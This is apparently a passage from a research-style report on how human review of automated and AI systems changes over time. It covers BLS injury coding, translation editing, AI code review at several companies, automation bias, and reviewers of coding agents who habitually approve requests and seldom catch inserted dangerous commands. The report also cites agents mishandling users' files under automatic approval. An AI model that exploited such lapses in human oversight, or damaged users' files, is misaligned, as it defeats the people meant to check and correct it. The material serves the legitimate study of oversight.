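Measure notes that coders reviewed the automatic codes in his training data, which ran to 2015. The model assigned 60% of occupation codes that year, but people still looked at every code that went into that data. At least for the early years, subtracting the automatic share in the table from 100% therefore doesn't give the share of codes that people reviewed.

BLS also runs automated checks for combinations of codes that cannot occur together, and regional and national staff review the results. To catch unexpected problems, Measure recommends expanding automatic coding slowly and holding back a sample of cases for continual reassessment. BLS's public accounts of the system do not give the size of this audit sample or the error rates found in it.

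In the 2017 test, the neural network got 21.4% of occupation codes wrong when it coded everything. In 2019, BLS left 10% of occupation codes to people. If the live model was no more accurate than the test version, a rough estimate is that it assigned the wrong occupation code in at least 11% of all cases. This is a minimum because it assumes the model would have got every code left to people wrong. Later checks may have corrected some of these errors.

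Despite the escaped errors, the data probably became more accurate as people did less of the coding, because the manual process had got 32% of occupation codes wrong. In most pipelines, that many escaped errors would be a reason to restore human review.

The model also checks people's work. It can pick out human codes that look improbable so that reviewers can concentrate on those. This was the first of the uses that Measure proposed in 2013, and BLS says its annual review of state coders' work still draws on its research into computer coding. This may improve the data, but it also creates review work that the percentages do not include.

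### The experiment with suggested codes

BLS also considered showing coders the model's most likely codes and letting them choose. A suggestion could save time, or lead a coder to accept a wrong code without much thought. *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2015) describes a plan to test this with 1,260 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

Each participant would choose job titles for 24 fictional injured workers, from ten options per case. All but a control group of 60 would see three suggestions. Some would be told that the program was highly accurate and others that it might make mistakes. The suggestions would come with probabilities, ranks or neither, and would appear before participants chose or afterwards, when they could still change their choice.

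In half of the cases, the displayed probabilities or ranks would conflict with what the case description implied. For example, a firefighter's case might list "firefighter" as the least likely title. Comparing people's choices in these cases with the correct titles would show how often they follow bad advice, which is close to a catch rate. The plan also included timing each choice, which could have shown whether any time saved came with lower accuracy.

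Kaplan explains that BLS had too few real coders for a study of this size. A poor early version might also have permanently discouraged them from using suggestions. The substitutes had a much easier job, with ten titles instead of more than 800. A half-hour session also could not show how coders' habits change over months. BLS planned a later study with its own coders, but does not appear to have published results from either study.

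### Staff hours

There is no published figure for later years to compare with the 25,000 hours that initial coding once took. Measure told Nextgov in *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019) that automation had freed staff to contact companies that had not supplied information and to review coded results. The time spent on initial coding must have fallen a great deal, but some of the time saved went to other work on the same survey.

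The percentages are also shares of codes, not cases, and a coder has to read the whole description even if only one code is missing. In 2022, people assigned 17% of occupation codes and between 5% and 8% of each other type of code. Coders therefore had to open between 17% and 48% of cases. The low figure assumes that every case missing another code was also missing its occupation code, and the high figure assumes that no case was missing more than one code. The same reasoning gives the ranges below.

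| Survey year | Codes left to people | Cases with at least one code left to people |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15% | 29% to 90% |
| 2022 | 8% | 17% to 48% |
| 2023 | 19% | 28% to 100% |

At the old workload and five minutes a case, the 2022 range implies about 4,300 to 12,000 hours of coding, compared with 2,000 if time fell in line with the number of codes. Five minutes is probably too long for a case with only one missing code, but the cases that reach people are also likely to be harder than average. The time saved may still be considerably smaller than a 92% automatic share suggests.

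### Where the next labels will come from

The system started with an unusually large number of labels because BLS had been coding injuries by hand for years. By 2017 it had 1.3 million cases to learn from. As the model took over the coding, people labeled fewer new cases, and few of those were typical.

People assigned only 8% of source codes in 2022, which left few new human labels for the model to learn from. With 200,000 cases a year, that is 16,000 labels for some 1,400 codes, or about 11 per code on average and far fewer for rare ones. This may be enough while the classification stays the same, but after a change like the one in 2023, the model needs new examples of ordinary cases as well as difficult ones. If BLS filled the gap with unchecked automatic codes, the model would learn from its own output.

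A random sample coded entirely by people would avoid that, provided the coders did not see the model's answers. Coding 5% of 200,000 cases this way would take about 830 hours a year at five minutes each and would supply 10,000 complete examples. The same sample could serve as an audit, but BLS would need experts to settle some of the codes, because the manual process often produced wrong codes in 2011.

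## Company reports from translation, customer support, logistics, code review and moderation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its automation figures every year, including the two years in which automation fell, whereas companies choose what to publish. But company reports cover pipelines with paid staff, and some of these pipelines are far larger than any trial. Airbnb, SF Express and the translation company Translated fed their workers' corrections back into a system, but people still checked every output. Human review fell much further at several software companies, mainly because they let automated checks approve low-risk code.

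### Translated's record of editing time

Translated is a company in Rome whose freelance translators correct machine drafts. Its *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* draws on more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. It defines time to edit as the time per word that a translator spends checking and correcting a passage. The average fell from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to 2 seconds in 2022, according to The Next Web (2023). At those speeds, a 1,000-word text would have taken about 58 minutes to check and correct in 2015 and 33 minutes in 2022.

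Translators need about one second per word to check a colleague's translation that requires no changes. The company Translated treats this as the minimum review time, and by that measure, better drafts had delivered about 60% of the possible time saving by 2022. Translators still reviewed every draft, so the saving came from shorter reviews.

Learning from corrections was only one possible cause of the decline, because the translators also changed engines. They first used Google's statistical engine and then its neural one. In 2018 Translated introduced ModernMT, which adapts to translators' corrections, and almost all of them soon preferred it. If adaptation had been the main cause, the decline should have steepened then. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* puts the average editing time at around 3 seconds in 2017 and just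 over 2 in 2022. With the 2015 figure, this implies a fall of about 0.25 seconds a year before ModernMT and 0.2 seconds a year afterwards. These are rounded numbers from two articles, but Translated also describes the trend as surprisingly linear.

Translated had expected editing time to drop with each new type of translation engine, but it fell steadily. The company suggests the decline was gradual because translators switched engines at different times. It attributes the decline to growth in computing power and data and to more efficient algorithms. Without a comparison model that was left unchanged, nobody can separate the effect of these improvements from that of the corrections. In the two controlled trials with translators, learning from corrections saved an estimated 4% and 10% of editing time, whereas Translated's average editing time fell by about a third between 2017 and 2022.

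Translated also left a lot of work out of its record. It removed sentences that translators did not change, which are the quickest to check and become more common as the engine improves. Suppose an edited sentence takes 2 seconds a word and an unedited one takes 1 second a word. If the share of unedited sentences rises from 20% to 50%, the true average falls from 1.8 to 1.5 seconds, but Translated's figure stays at 2. The company also removed sentences that matched a stored earlier translation, and jobs for large customers, whose customised engines made editing much faster. Reusing past human work probably saves the most time in these cases, so the published trend may understate its benefit.

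Translated reports that the number of errors in finished translations did not change significantly over the period, which suggests that editing time did not fall because translators became careless. The first reviewer removed about 80% of the errors in machine drafts, reducing them from about 50 per thousand words to about 10, and a second reviewer halved that to 5.

Better drafts may not reduce the total hours either. Translated expects that once drafts contain only 10 errors per thousand words, the same two reviews will reduce that to 2 for the same budget, so customers would get better translations for the same amount of human work. The company also predicts at least ten times as many requests for professional translation. If each word took half as long to edit, a tenfold increase in volume would still require five times the hours.

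At the 2015–2022 rate, the average would have reached about 1.1 seconds by late 2026, but Translated does not appear to have published a newer figure. Its *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* repeats that editing time has fallen for more than a decade, and its *Reducing Post-Editing Time While Getting More from Machine Translation* describes the company's current model, Lara, as learning from edits in real time. Neither gives a new average. The first also warns that fluent drafts make serious errors easier to overlook, so any further fall in editing time could come partly from translators missing more errors.

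### Airbnb's support agents

At Airbnb, supplying corrections added to support agents' work. Zhao and colleagues ran a trial with 40 agents who answered American customers by message, and collected their labels on more than 5,000 support cases. Each agent labelled about 11 cases a day. After retraining, agents still handled every case, but they adopted the system's suggestions 4.5% more often. Zhao and colleagues do not specify whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points.

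Agents compared two drafts, explained their choice, rated the documents behind the draft and reported missing information. The median times for these four steps add up to almost 6 minutes a case, or about an hour a day for 11 cases. The mean times add up to nearly 16 minutes a case, or almost three hours a day. Zhao and colleagues prefer the medians because a few very long times pull up the means. Total workload depends on the mean, but some of the long times may include interruptions. The agents remained about as productive as colleagues who did no labelling, which suggests that the work took closer to one hour a day than three.

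Suppose, as an invented example, that a company spends 500 hours labelling 5,000 cases at 6 minutes each, and that adoption then rises by 4.5 percentage points. If each adopted draft saves an agent two minutes, the company would save nine minutes per 100 later cases. It would need about 330,000 later cases to recover the labelling time. A large company may handle that many, but its products and policies might change first.

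The labels that agents gave during their normal work improved the model on later cases, but labels from separate annotators would have achieved about 60% of the gain. The original system scored 0.658 for helpfulness, a version trained on the separate annotators' labels scored 0.691, and the version trained on the agents' labels scored 0.713.

A better base model could also provide much of the improvement that came from the labels. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training with models of different sizes, the agents' labels raised the helpfulness score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 0.37 to 0.64. A model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.63 without the labels and 0.64 with them.

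Zhao and colleagues list case resolution time and the amount of editing as measures for future work. Either would reflect the review burden more closely than adoption does. They also warn that labelling may tire agents over a longer period, and propose replacing the full procedure with short optional questions.

### SF Express's damage audits

The audit system at SF Express recommends whether to approve or reject an appeal about liability for damaged goods. Auditors see the recommendation and then decide the case themselves. Developers revise the rules after five or more similar errors, treating the auditors' decisions as the right answers. Zha and colleagues describe 22 days of this process, covering 3,349 cases.

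SF Express replaced a language model that was 72.7% accurate with a program of fixed rules that was 79.6% accurate, so the reported rise reflects both the change of system and the corrections. The company also used the test cases to develop the rules. On 1,462 cases held out of development, accuracy rose only from 77.0% for an earlier version of the program to 77.3% for the final one.

About three-quarters of appeals succeed, so a program that approved everything would already look fairly accurate.

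| Test cases | Accuracy if all approved | Accuracy of final rules | Share of rejections the rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 993 used to develop the rules | 74.6% | 79.6% | 39% |
| 1,462 kept apart | 76.6% | 77.3% | 29% |
| 894 recent cases, which informed the last changes | 74.6% | 76.8% | 34% |

On the cases set aside for testing, the rules were less than one percentage point more accurate than automatic approval, a difference that could be due to chance. They were still more useful because they found 29% of the appeals that auditors rejected. But if SF Express had let the program decide alone, it would have wrongly approved about 17 of every 100 appeals.

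Zha and colleagues expect high-confidence cases to gradually start skipping review as accuracy improves, but the program's confidence was too unreliable a basis for choosing which cases could skip it. In a test on 139 other cases, the program was highly confident in 72 of its 103 correct decisions and in 23 of its 36 wrong ones. Accepting every high-confidence decision without review would have removed 68% of the reviews, but 24% of the accepted decisions would have been wrong, compared with 26% if every decision had been accepted.

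Accuracy appeared to fall from 81.1% to 77.3% because the two figures come from different test sets. The first was measured on the cases used to develop the rules, and the second on cases kept separate, which were harder for the program. Moving from a hard test set to an easy one could similarly create a false improvement.

Even if the test set had been consistent, these results might overstate the program's accuracy, because auditors saw its recommendation before deciding and may have been influenced by it. Zha and colleagues call this their most important caveat for anyone who uses such decisions to evaluate a system, and recommend having auditors label some cases without seeing the system's output.

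### ByteDance's code reviewer

In code review, one programmer usually checks another's proposed change before it enters the product. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that comments on such changes automatically. One language model looks for violations of 219 rules, and a second discards comments that appear wrong. Sun, Xu and colleagues report that 75% of the remaining comments were correct and that more than 12,000 people used the tool each week.

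ByteDance's code review tool learns from developers in two ways. People label its comments as right or wrong, and ByteDance adds these labels to the training data. The company also tracks the outdated rate, the share of comments whose flagged lines a developer later changes, and drops rules whose comments are correct but seldom lead to a change. The outdated rate for Go code was 26.7%.

This rate takes almost no effort to collect, but it is a rough measure of usefulness because developers change many lines for reasons unrelated to the comments. If they would have changed 10% of the flagged lines anyway, the comments can account for only about 17 of the 27 points.

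The rate can also rise without the tool finding any more problems. About a fifth of all comments concerned unexplained numbers or text in the code, and developers acted on only 19% of those. The paper's figures for each type of comment imply an average outdated rate of about 23.5% across all types. Dropping the comments on unexplained numbers and text would raise it to about 24.7%. This would save developers from reading some unhelpful comments, but the tool would be no better at finding bugs.

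ByteDance requires experienced reviewers to examine every change. More than half of reviews take about 15 minutes and the rest take longer. With a higher outdated rate, reviews might be shorter, if developers fix the flagged problems before a colleague looks, or longer, if the comments start discussions. The outdated rate cannot show which happens.

### Less human review through risk rules and machine reviewers

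Meta no longer has people review many of its code changes. Its developers' changes roughly doubled in length within a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, so each developer produced about three times as much code and reviewers could not keep up. In response, Meta introduced a system called RADAR, which Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*.

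RADAR first excludes sensitive kinds of code. A statistical model then estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious failure, and a language model reads the code. The language model can approve a change only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Automated tests follow. By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into the product.

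Meta loosened one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.3% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues do not report the earlier approval rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. They also do not report the total number of changes at Meta, which is needed to calculate the review rate.

People's earlier decisions have a small effect on which changes skip review. Changes from one of Meta's automated coding tasks can skip review only if the task has a clean record over 60 days, including few rejections by human reviewers. This rule can reduce review as a task proves reliable, even if the model behind it never improves. RADAR also allows some changes to enter the product before a person has reviewed them. The review must still be done later, unless the change also passes a stricter check that waives it.

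Developers later undid RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and serious failures were 50 times rarer. Since RADAR selects safe changes, these figures do not show that it reviews better than people do. The paper also reports that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%". A time cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figure presumably refers to a ratio.

A fairer test compares low-risk changes that skip review with those that people review. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* makes this comparison for the company's own code. Developers had to undo 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed and none of the 671 that skipped review. Vercel calculates that the true rate of undone changes in the unreviewed group was probably below 0.6%. Both groups may contain errors that nobody has noticed yet.

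The only change that caused an incident during Vercel's experiment was one that the classifier had rated high-risk and a human reviewer had approved. Engineers can correct the classifier by clicking a link marked "Incorrect?", and Vercel reviews each of these reports. These corrections may improve the classifier, but the large fall in human review came from letting low-risk changes skip it.

The shape of a decline can help distinguish a new rule from gradual learning. Stark, writing for the software company Ona, describes the fall in waiting times after Ona's first automatic approval on March 13, 2026 as "a step function, not a gradual trend". Learning from corrections would normally produce a gradual decline, although scheduled retraining can also produce sudden drops. Ona changed how it assigned human reviewers at the same time, so the drop has more than one possible cause.

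Duolingo used a similar bot to assess the risk of each change. Deitke (2026), in *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI*, reports that the time to merge a change fell from 18 to 12 hours without an increase in defects. The company was also training its staff to use AI, and Deitke says the programme covered more than 300 engineers. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, reports that more than 19% of the company's changes go through without a human reviewer.

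Merge times mostly measure waiting. If a change waits two hours for a colleague who then spends five minutes on it, automatic approval lets the change merge about two hours sooner but saves only five minutes of work. At Vercel, the median merge took 0.5 hours without review and 2.3 hours with it, but reviewers would not have spent the 1.8-hour difference reading code.

### Anthropic's review of its own code

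In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a group of AI agents that look for bugs in proposed code changes, as described in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. The share of changes that received substantial comments rose from 16% to 54%. The agents could not approve changes, and approval was "still a human call".

By October, the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was using a classifier to decide whether a change needed approval from two people, one person or nobody. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says some parts of the code always require a person. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author. It tracks human approvals, human comments, waiting time, and whether developers have to undo more changes or deal with more incidents.

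Between June and September, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that developers had to undo fell by more than 40%. The number of bad changes may still have risen. If the volume exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, developers would have undone 20% more changes than before. Reverts also depend on how quickly people notice a problem and whether they fix it with another change instead.

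The team could hardly have kept its old procedure as the volume grew. In Anthropic's main codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. If people spent even one minute on each, review would take more than 500 hours a day. Machine review can continue without people. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions one change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

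When an agent finds a new kind of bug, Anthropic's security team updates the written instructions that Claude follows when it writes code, according to Clinton in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Because the agent supplies the correction, a fall in human review here is not evidence that the model has learned from reviewers.

People still approve all changes to some codebases and check a sample of the automatic approvals, with riskier ones more likely to be chosen. Clinton does not give the size of the sample or the number of errors found in it. New AI reviewers begin by posting comments for people to approve. Clinton reports that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs that people missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

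### What each company measured

All the figures in this table come from the companies themselves.

| Company | Human feedback to the system | Main measure | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | Edits, since 2018 | Seconds per word | Every draft, but faster |
| Airbnb | Preferences, reasons and missing documents | Adoption of suggestions | Every case, plus labelling |
| SF Express | Auditors' decisions | Accuracy on past cases | Every case |
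| ByteDance | Labels and later code changes | Share of comments followed by a change | Every change |
| Meta | Past rejections, as one condition for skipping review | Changes approved and later undone | None for some low-risk changes |
| Vercel | Reports of wrong risk ratings | Changes later undone, merge time | None for 58% of changes in one codebase |
| Anthropic (Claude Code) | Mainly bugs that agents find | Changes merged and later undone | Zero, one or two people, by risk |

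None of the companies in the table has published total human review time before and after the change, together with a comparison against a frozen model. The company Translated measures review time directly, but only per word and for selected sentences.

Published cases are also likely to be better than average because companies have little reason to announce a disappointing pilot. Suppose 100 companies test a system that has no effect, and their adoption rates change only by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If only the 25 companies with the best results publish, their average reported gain will be about 5 points, even if each company reports its result honestly.

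A company can also choose the measure after seeing the results. Outsiders cannot tell whether Airbnb reported adoption because it was the natural measure or because resolution times did not improve. The choice of period matters too, since a company that stops measuring after a good quarter does not record what happens when its rules or products next change. If BLS had published its injury-coding figures only up to 2022, readers would not have seen the automatic share fall the following year.

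Some of these companies have a commercial interest in good results. Anthropic sells the kind of automated review it describes, at an average of $15 to $25 per review, and Translated sells translation. This is not a reason to reject their figures, but it makes the figures they did not report more important.

Selective reporting does not always make a system look better. Translated's exclusions probably leave out part of the saving. Zha and colleagues published the comparison with automatic approval that makes their own results look modest. They also reported that an employee's simpler version of the rules, which had skipped the usual checks, scored only 66.8%. A company would give readers much better evidence than another report of success if it named its measures before a pilot and published the results whatever they were.

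### Moderation figures required by law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish content moderation reports every six months, whether the results are good or bad. The reports must include indicators of how accurate automated moderation is, the number of complaints and reversed decisions, and the staff working on moderation in each EU language.

Staff numbers reflect the review burden more directly than most of the measures in the table, but they need to be compared with the amount of content, and one moderator may work in several languages. A platform may also need fewer moderators because it has loosened its rules, lost users or raised the share of posts that software removes without review. Moderators' decisions may have trained that software, but a falling headcount does not show how much of the drop came from that training.

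Error rates based on complaints are also incomplete. Suppose users appeal 2% of removals and the platform reverses half of those. The platform has found errors in 1% of its removals, but there may be many more among the 98% that nobody appealed. This figure also excludes harmful posts that the software left online. Measuring both kinds of error would require auditing a sample of both removed posts and posts left online.

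## How reviewers change as the model improves

Corrections, reversed decisions and upheld complaints reflect only the errors that somebody noticed. As a model improves, corrections may fall faster than errors because reviewers notice a smaller share of the errors. Reviewers may have come to trust the model, errors may have become rare, or reviewers may be out of practice.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs a week, and people review all of them and never change a correct one. At first, 10% of the outputs are wrong and the catch rate is 80%. Later, only 2% are wrong, but the catch rate has dropped to 50%. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the catch rate halved and the model had not improved.

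| | Wrong outputs | Catch rate | Corrections | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| Better model, less watchful reviewers | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Same model, less watchful reviewers | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 600 |

With the better model, corrections fall eightfold and errors fivefold, but escaped errors fall only by half, from 2% of outputs to 1%. An operator who assumed a catch rate of 80% would conclude from the 100 corrections that 25 errors had escaped, a quarter of the true number. With the unimproved model, corrections halve while escaped errors triple, so an operator who counted only corrections would wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

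Reviewers also spend more time reviewing for each error they correct. At one minute per output, they correct nearly five errors an hour at the start, but about one every 100 minutes with the better model.

### Accepting a model's wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when the evidence shows that it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI system, and some were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and the most experienced just over 45%.

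People do better when they have learned where a system is weak. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) followed 18 senior medical students and recent graduates through about eight hours of work each. The participants had to find every clinical term in a doctor's notes and link it to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. In the first stage they marked the terms themselves, and the software then offered most participants ten possible concepts for each. These suggestions cut the median time per term from 6 seconds to 3.

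Participants usually noticed when the right concept was missing from the list. They searched further for more than 80% of the terms that the software handled badly, but for only 17% of those it handled well. For one group, Levy and colleagues removed the right concept from some lists where the software would normally have offered it. That group searched further for 73% of these terms and got 53% fully right. The other groups got 76% fully right. The participants had learned which terms the software could handle, and they checked those less.

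In the second stage, the software marked many terms and filled in their concepts in advance. How many errors participants caught depended on the kind of error. The median participant accepted 17% of the wrong concepts. Participants who saw marks on words that needed none kept a third of those marks. Participants did worst with terms that the software had left unmarked. Those with suggestions marked 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for those without. Only three people worked without suggestions, but comparing participants with their own first-stage results shows the same drop.

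A reviewer can see a wrong concept on the screen but can find an omission only by reading the whole text. Suggestions still slightly raised the share of all terms that people got right, so they may be worth having if an organisation uses the output directly. If it also trains the model on that output, the omissions may enter the training data.

The participants did not notice that they were marking fewer terms, and all those who saw suggestions said the suggestions made the remaining terms easier to find. More skilled participants were not reliably better at rejecting wrong suggestions. One participant, who had been less accurate than average in the earlier stage, accepted only 8% of the wrong concepts, while another accepted 58%. Labels showing the software's confidence made no noticeable difference.

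The suggestions saved little time. Compared with starting from nothing, a correct suggestion saved about 2 seconds, but a wrong one added about 5. At those speeds, suggestions save time only if more than about 70% are right. In this study 81% were, which works out to an average saving of less than a second per suggestion.

### Missing errors because they are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

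Some of these misses are slips by people who have seen nothing in picture after picture and start to answer too quickly. They often realise it a moment later. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people change their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. But people still missed many of the rare targets when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave them the same chance with more difficult pictures.

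The effect also appears in trained professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in a test session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

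In the volunteers' search task, the miss rate roughly doubled, from 16% to 30%, when targets became ten times rarer. In the example above, the catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, so the miss rate rises more, from 20% to 50%. Rarity would probably have to combine with trust or fatigue to cause a rise that large.

A good confidence gate reduces the low-prevalence effect because it concentrates errors in the review queue. The effect should be stronger where people check every output of an accurate model, and strongest in audits of automatically accepted outputs, which contain very few errors.

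### Losing skill

Reviewers who rely on a model may also get worse at the task itself. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection at the end of 2021. It compared examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a statistically significant drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

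This was an observational comparison of two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. The centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may find less. The patients may also have been healthier. Even the doctors who used AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the earlier 28.4%. A loss of skill should matter less when the AI is helping, so some of the decline probably had another cause. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they could have become less attentive.

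A review pipeline could have a similar effect for a different reason. When a gate filters out the easy cases, reviewers no longer see ordinary items, and new staff have fewer chances to learn what a correct output looks like. None of the trials in the earlier sections lasted long enough to test this.

### What approval rates reveal

People who use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, check the code an agent writes and approve actions such as deleting files, whose effects may never appear in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied these two kinds of review separately. They know little about whether developers who read an agent's code carefully also look closely at the actions it requests.

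*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people on GitHub who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents during seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's first reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

The agents may have written better code, since they received updates during those months. Yu, Jia and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they cannot rule this out. They did find that the typical pull request had not become smaller and that approval of human-written code in the same projects had fallen. They favour habituation, meaning that people inspect less after many uneventful reviews, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to write fewer comments. But better code would also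 raise approval rates and give reviewers less to comment on.

Approval of actions is easier to test, because researchers can insert a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests that Claude Code makes before acting. A careful person might do the same if nearly all of the requests are harmless. To measure how often people catch a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

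The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands and that it made the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. The testers refused only six commands that the check let through, so adding their review to the check would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

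Many people stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (each turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

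Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently rather than less. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more cautious reading of the same data, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

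Many interruptions are not corrections. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing context or a correction in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. People who got poor results may also have given up long before their 750th session, leaving a group whose work suits automatic approval. The data do not include the number of harmful actions each group let through, so it is unclear whether supervision weakened.

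Automatic approval lets some failures through. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. The paper covers only reported failures, so it does not show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

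Approvals are also a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, warns that someone who keeps approving requests may be tired or under pressure to deliver. A tool that learned which permissions to grant from those approvals would treat the effects of fatigue or pressure as preferences.

### New mistakes after an update

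Reviewers can sensibly check less where a model is reliable, until the model changes. An updated model can be more accurate overall and still get items wrong that the old one got right, and reviewers have stopped checking those items closely.

Suppose the old model makes 1,000 errors, all on handwritten forms, and reviewers catch 80% of errors on those forms but only 20% on printed ones. The new model makes 400 errors on handwritten forms and 200 on printed ones. Total errors fall by 40%, but the errors that reviewers miss rise from 200 to 240. Corrections fall by 55%, from 800 to 360, so the update looks more successful than it would have with careful reviewers.

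In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers judge whether products on a simulated assembly line were defective, with advice from a simulated AI. When an update made the AI more accurate but changed where it made mistakes, the workers and the AI together performed worse. Hatherley (2025) notes in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that performance recovers once people learn the new pattern of mistakes, but serious errors can get through in the meantime.

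An update is compatible to the extent that the new model gets right what the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues found on three prediction tasks, including credit risk and deaths in hospital, that ordinary retraining does not produce compatible updates. Retraining can introduce new errors even without new data. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, trained a simple credit model twice on the same examples, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Both versions were about 70% accurate, but the second got wrong 5.5% of the cases that the first had got right.

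Faulty labels can make compatibility much worse while overall accuracy improves. Srivastava and colleagues trained a character-recognition model on a small clean dataset, then retrained it on five times as much data, with some labels swapped between similar characters. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit zero fell from 89% to 10%. A fraud check that relied on the model to tell "G00gle" from "Google" would have stopped working after the update.

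One remedy is to penalise new mistakes more heavily during training. Bansal and colleagues add λ times the usual penalty for a mistake whenever the old model had the case right, so with λ = 1 such a mistake counts double. They report that this makes updates more compatible while keeping them accurate. When Srivastava and colleagues tried it on an image classifier whose training data mixed up cars and trucks, overall accuracy and compatibility both improved, but accuracy on cars and trucks often stayed below the overall figure and did not reach the level that clean labels would have given.

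In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained models that predict weeks of dangerously high blood sugar, using records from 496 young people with diabetes. No clinicians took part. Up to 7% of predictions flipped between one version and the next, more often for older children, girls and patients from poorer or less educated families. Retraining on all past data gave the most stable predictions. Retraining on only the latest batch gave less stable predictions and was hardly more accurate than not retraining at all. Pipelines that learn only from recent corrections could have the same problems.

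An update can also change which cases people see. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used 78,475 visits to one hospital to study a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission. They compared ordinary retraining with an update that also used laboratory results, which most but not all patients had. Each model listed the riskiest 20% of visits for attention.

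| Version | Share of all admitted patients on the list | Share of admitted patients without lab results on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Update with lab results | 38.4% | 4.2% |
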